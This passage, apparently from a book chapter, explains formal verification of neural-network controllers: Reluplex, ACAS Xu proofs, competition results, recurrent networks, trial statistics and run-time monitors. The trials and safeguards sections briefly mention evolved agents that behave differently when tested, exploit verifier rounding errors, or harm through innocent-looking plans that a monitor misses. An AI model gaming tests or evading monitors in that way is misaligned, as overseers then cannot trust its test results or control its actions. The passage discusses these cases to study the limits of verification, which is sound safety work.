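- The sum for unit A is 1.5 × left − 1.0 × right. It is at least 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so A is at least tanh(0.9) ≈ 0.72.
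- The sum for unit B is −0.5 × left + 2.0 × right. It is at most −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so B is at most tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20.
- The steering value is therefore at most tanh(−1.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.20) ≈ −0.61.

The robot steers left at every reading in this range, and three lines of arithmetic are enough to prove it.

Interval arithmetic is often less precise than this. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network with one input, *x*, and two hidden units. The units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. One unit receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs:

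*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

Suppose *y* is the power sent to a motor that overheats above 1.5, and *x* can be anything from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts *y* between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out overheating. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although they can never be active together.

Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and *y* is between 0 and 1. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and *y* is again between 0 and 1, so the motor is safe in both cases.

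Each ReLU that might be active or inactive doubles the number of cases to check. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Interval bounds reduce the number by showing that some units are always active or always inactive over the stated range, so only the remaining units need to be split into cases.

No verification method is likely to be fast on every network. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a claimed violation can be checked quickly by running the network, but nobody knows a method that always finds a violation quickly if there is one. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Pieces like this can represent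 any puzzle in a large family for which no fast general method is known, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve all of those puzzles quickly.

### Proofs about aircraft networks

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, avoids most splits by guessing values and then repairing them. Suppose we want to know whether the tiny network can output at least 0.5 when *x* is between 0 and 1. Reluplex sets the output to 0.5, then has to change the first hidden unit's output, that unit's sum, and finally the input to match. Every rule of the network now holds, so the network can output 0.5 when *x* = 0.5, and Reluplex has found this without any splits. It splits on a unit only after several repairs have failed.

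Katz and colleagues applied their verification method to 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a table of over 2 gigabytes. Each has 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, which is small by the standard used here. Engineers trained these networks instead of evolving them. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't exclude errors at inputs that nobody simulated.

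The network scores each piece of advice and gives the one with the lowest score. One property was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. This took about four and a half days of computing. It also proved that none of the 42 networks tested advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. In another case it found an input at which a network disagreed with the original table, an error that simulations had also revealed.

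Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of the latest annual contest, held in July 2026, which included 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers solved all of them, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. The original attempts at some of these problems had taken days or never finished. In the main part of the contest, the best verifier solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems.

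The contest's largest network has 138 million weights, but a network's size is a poor guide to how much a proof about it establishes. A typical proof about a large image network shows that tiny changes to one particular picture don't change its label, and the result doesn't apply to any other picture.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect or unsupported answer from 8 of the 13 competing programs, including one from the winner. Rounding is part of the problem, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that, because of rounding, Reluplex's answers aren't guaranteed to be correct.

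A verifier needs only a network's wiring and weights, so it can work on an evolved network as well as a trained one, but published proofs about evolved networks seem to be rare. They would be useful for work such as Gavra and van Kampen's *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, which combines neuroevolution with reinforcement learning to find flight controllers that can cope with faults. Current verifiers should be able to prove many simple properties of an evolved feedforward ReLU network with 10,000 connections, but most evolved agents are harder to verify.

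### Loops and changing weights

A verifier can turn a recurrent network into a feedforward one by unrolling it, which means making a separate copy of the units for each time step. Ten units over 100 steps become 1,000 units. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) notes that this quickly becomes infeasible because the difficulty of verification can grow exponentially with the number of units. The proof also covers only those 100 steps.

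The alternative is to find an invariant, a condition that stays true from one step to the next. Suppose a unit starts at 0, and at each step its new value is max(0, 0.5 × old value + input), with inputs between 0 and 1. If the old value is at most 2, the new one is at most 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Since the unit starts at 0, it never exceeds 2. It is hard to find a suitable invariant for a network whose units all affect one another. Continuous-time networks like Beer's add another difficulty, because the proof must also cover the times between the computer's calculations of the state.

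No method of proof can succeed for every recurrent network. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that idealised recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the result requires unlimited running time and numbers of unlimited precision. With unlimited precision, a single unit can store a list of any length in the digits of its activity. If the unit holds 0.37, which represents the list 3, 7, it can add a 5 to the front by calculating (5 + 0.37)/10 = 0.537. A small, fixed number of such units can hold a Turing machine's whole memory.

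Some questions about Turing machines are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives the classic example of the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given machine will ever stop. A network could simulate the machine and switch on a particular output unit when the machine stops, so no verifier can decide for every such network whether that unit will ever switch on. A verifier may still be able to decide for a particular network, as was possible for a single unit using the invariant.

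Real computers have finite precision, which removes the undecidability. Ten units that each store a 32-bit number have 2³²⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶. With a constant input, the network must eventually repeat a state and then cycle, so simulating it until the first repeat would show everything it will ever do. There are far too many states for this to help in practice, unless the network repeats one quickly.

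Plasticity creates a different problem because it changes the weights that the proof assumed. Suppose the robot's weights change by Hebb's rule with a learning rate of 0.1, and all activities lie between −1 and 1. Each weight can then change by up to 0.1 per step, so fifteen steps could take the weight of −1.2 to 0.3, the change that made the robot turn away from the lamp.

A proof can allow for weights that change as the network learns by covering a range of weights as well as a range of inputs. NNV, one of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, can handle some changes to the weights. But the learning rule has to keep the weights inside the range, and the range has to be narrow enough for the property to hold throughout. An agent that can learn something its designer didn't foresee probably needs a wide range.

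### The world outside the network

The ACAS Xu proofs concern the advice the networks give. Katz and colleagues left for later the question of whether following that advice prevents collisions. Genin, Papusha and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, count about 50 proven properties of these networks but still ask whether anyone can verify the safety of such a system even in principle. One difficulty they list is that the effects of many decisions accumulate, so a sequence of advice could lead to a crash even if each piece looks reasonable.

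In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the aircraft and the networks together and found the system unsafe. So a network can have many desirable properties, all proved correctly, and still be part of a system that fails at its main job.

A verifier needs a model of the physical world to prove anything about collisions. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts after a tenth of a second, and slows by 2 metres per second every second when it brakes. It travels 0.1 metres before braking and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 metres while braking. If its network always brakes when a wall is 0.35 metres ahead, the robot won't hit the wall.

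*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) divides the work in a similar way. One proof shows that any controller that respects certain limits is safe, and another shows that the network respects them. With this approach, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a simulated car with a neural controller never collides with its neighbours on a highway, however long the trip, even if its reaction time and braking force vary.

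These conclusions hold only as far as the model is accurate. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking, it needs 0.6 metres to stop, and the proof about 0.35 metres no longer guarantees its safety. The reality gap thus affects proofs as well as scores. Evolution makes this worse when it exploits a faulty simulator, since a verifier using the same simulator would have the same fault. Such a verifier could have proved that Sims's twitching creatures swim at speeds that are physically impossible.

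The pole-balancing tasks common in neuroevolution are a sensible place to start verifying networks, because their physics is simple and well known. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015) used a model of the physical system to study the safety of a neural controller for a cart and pole. Nobody has a comparable model for an agent in an open-ended world.

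### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier also needs a property in mathematical form, and it checks that property exactly as written, even if the property is wrong. One property in the Reluplex experiments was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice for a distant, slow intruder. The program found violations in 35 networks. Katz and colleagues later judged that the property was wrong and the networks' behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice.

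The opposite mistake, proving a property that a useless agent could also satisfy, is more dangerous. For example, "the robot never hits a wall" is true of a robot that never moves. An evolved agent can satisfy a badly chosen property as easily as it can exploit a badly chosen fitness function, and a proof would show only that the agent satisfies that property.

Some of the competition's problems, called safeNLP, show how far a formula can be from its intended meaning. They use small networks to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, after another program has turned each sentence into 30 numbers. The experimenters generated rephrasings of a sentence, drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting points, and used verifiers to try to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. Such a proof is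 exact, but only the examples connect the box to the meaning of the question. A rephrasing that they didn't generate may fall outside the box, and most points inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

Nobody knows how to write "intelligent" or "harmless" as a formula over a network's inputs and outputs. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a range of tasks, so a proof of intelligence would need a mathematical description of all those tasks. A proof of harmlessness would need a mathematical description of everything people value that the agent could damage. Proofs can therefore support narrow claims about an evolved agent, such as that it never exceeds a speed limit, long before they can support the claims that matter most for general intelligence.

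### What trials without failures show

When a proof is out of reach, trials can still limit how often an agent fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a network fails in 1% of trials, the chance of 300 trials without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So after 300 clean trials, an experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below a small value *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For a limit of one in a million, that is about three million trials.

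These numbers soon become impractical. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) quotes an aviation requirement that the probability of a catastrophic failure be below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. Demonstrating this by trials alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Simulation is faster, but the result then depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

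The trials also have to be independent and new. Three hundred time steps from one drive count as one trial, and so do 300 repeats from the same starting position if nothing varies. Trials used to select the agent don't count.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the network will be used in conditions like those of the test. Three hundred successes with the lamp on the left put no upper limit on the failure rate with the lamp on the right. Ofria's organisms behaved differently when tested, so they could have passed any number of trials in the test environment. And if a robot fails for only one lamp position in a thousand, an opponent who finds that position can put the lamp there every time.

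*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines proof with statistics. It uses verification to find which actions a network might take in each region of inputs, then uses a model of how the system moves to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. This removes the need to sample the network's decisions, but the limit is only as reliable as the model of the system.

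### Safeguards around an unverified network

Engineers can often avoid verifying the network itself by putting a simpler device between it and the motors, and verifying that device instead. For the robot, a short program could measure the distance to the nearest wall and brake at 0.35 metres, whatever the network does. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, describes such run-time monitoring as a way to create a safety envelope around a network. This kind of monitoring works equally well whether the network has 10,000 weights or a billion, even if the weights keep changing.

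Restricting the available actions is simpler still, and showing its effect doesn't require analysing the network. If the robot's motor can't drive it faster than 0.2 metres per second, a collision has one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at 1 metre per second.

Both safeguards need a safe action to fall back on. A wheeled robot can stop, but an aeroplane in flight can't. A monitor also has to detect the danger with its own sensors, and if it is too cautious it will keep the agent from doing anything useful.

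An agent that evolves with a monitor may come to depend on it. For example, a robot that never learned to brake would score well as long as the monitor always braked for it. This dependence is acceptable if the monitor stays in place. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same safeguard, based on a verified family of simple controllers, both while training a network and afterwards. The resulting controllers often did better than unverified ones.

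Another option is to restrict the search to networks with a provable property. In *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, Sun and Shoukry (2021) use a model of the system to work out a family of safe ReLU networks. Whenever training takes the network outside that family, they adjust its weights to bring it back. An evolutionary program could presumably do the same after each mutation.

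The essay *Formal verification the ultimate fitness function* argues that verification could guide evolutionary search directly and give much faster feedback than real-world trials. But verification can be slow even for the small controllers considered here. At the competition's limit of 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, 20,000 fitness evaluations could take up to 27 days on one machine. Simple interval bounds are much faster to compute, and they also give a graded score, such as how far the worst possible output lies from the forbidden range. A graded score helps guide the search because a plain "proved" or "not proved" would give most networks the same score as their neighbors.

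A search that rewards proofs would also reward networks that exploit mistakes in the verifier. Feldt's landing programs scored well by making a number too large for the computer to store, and a network could similarly evolve to exploit rounding errors. Most of the verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer, even though the problems had not been evolved to fool them. The best defence is probably to have a separate, much simpler program check every proof, as Marabou's proof checker does.

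These safeguards suit agents that can do damage in a few known ways, such as a wheeled robot whose monitor has to detect walls and people. A monitor for a generally intelligent agent would have to detect any kind of harm, including harm from plans in which each action looks innocent. Its designer would again need a definition of "harmless", which nobody can write.
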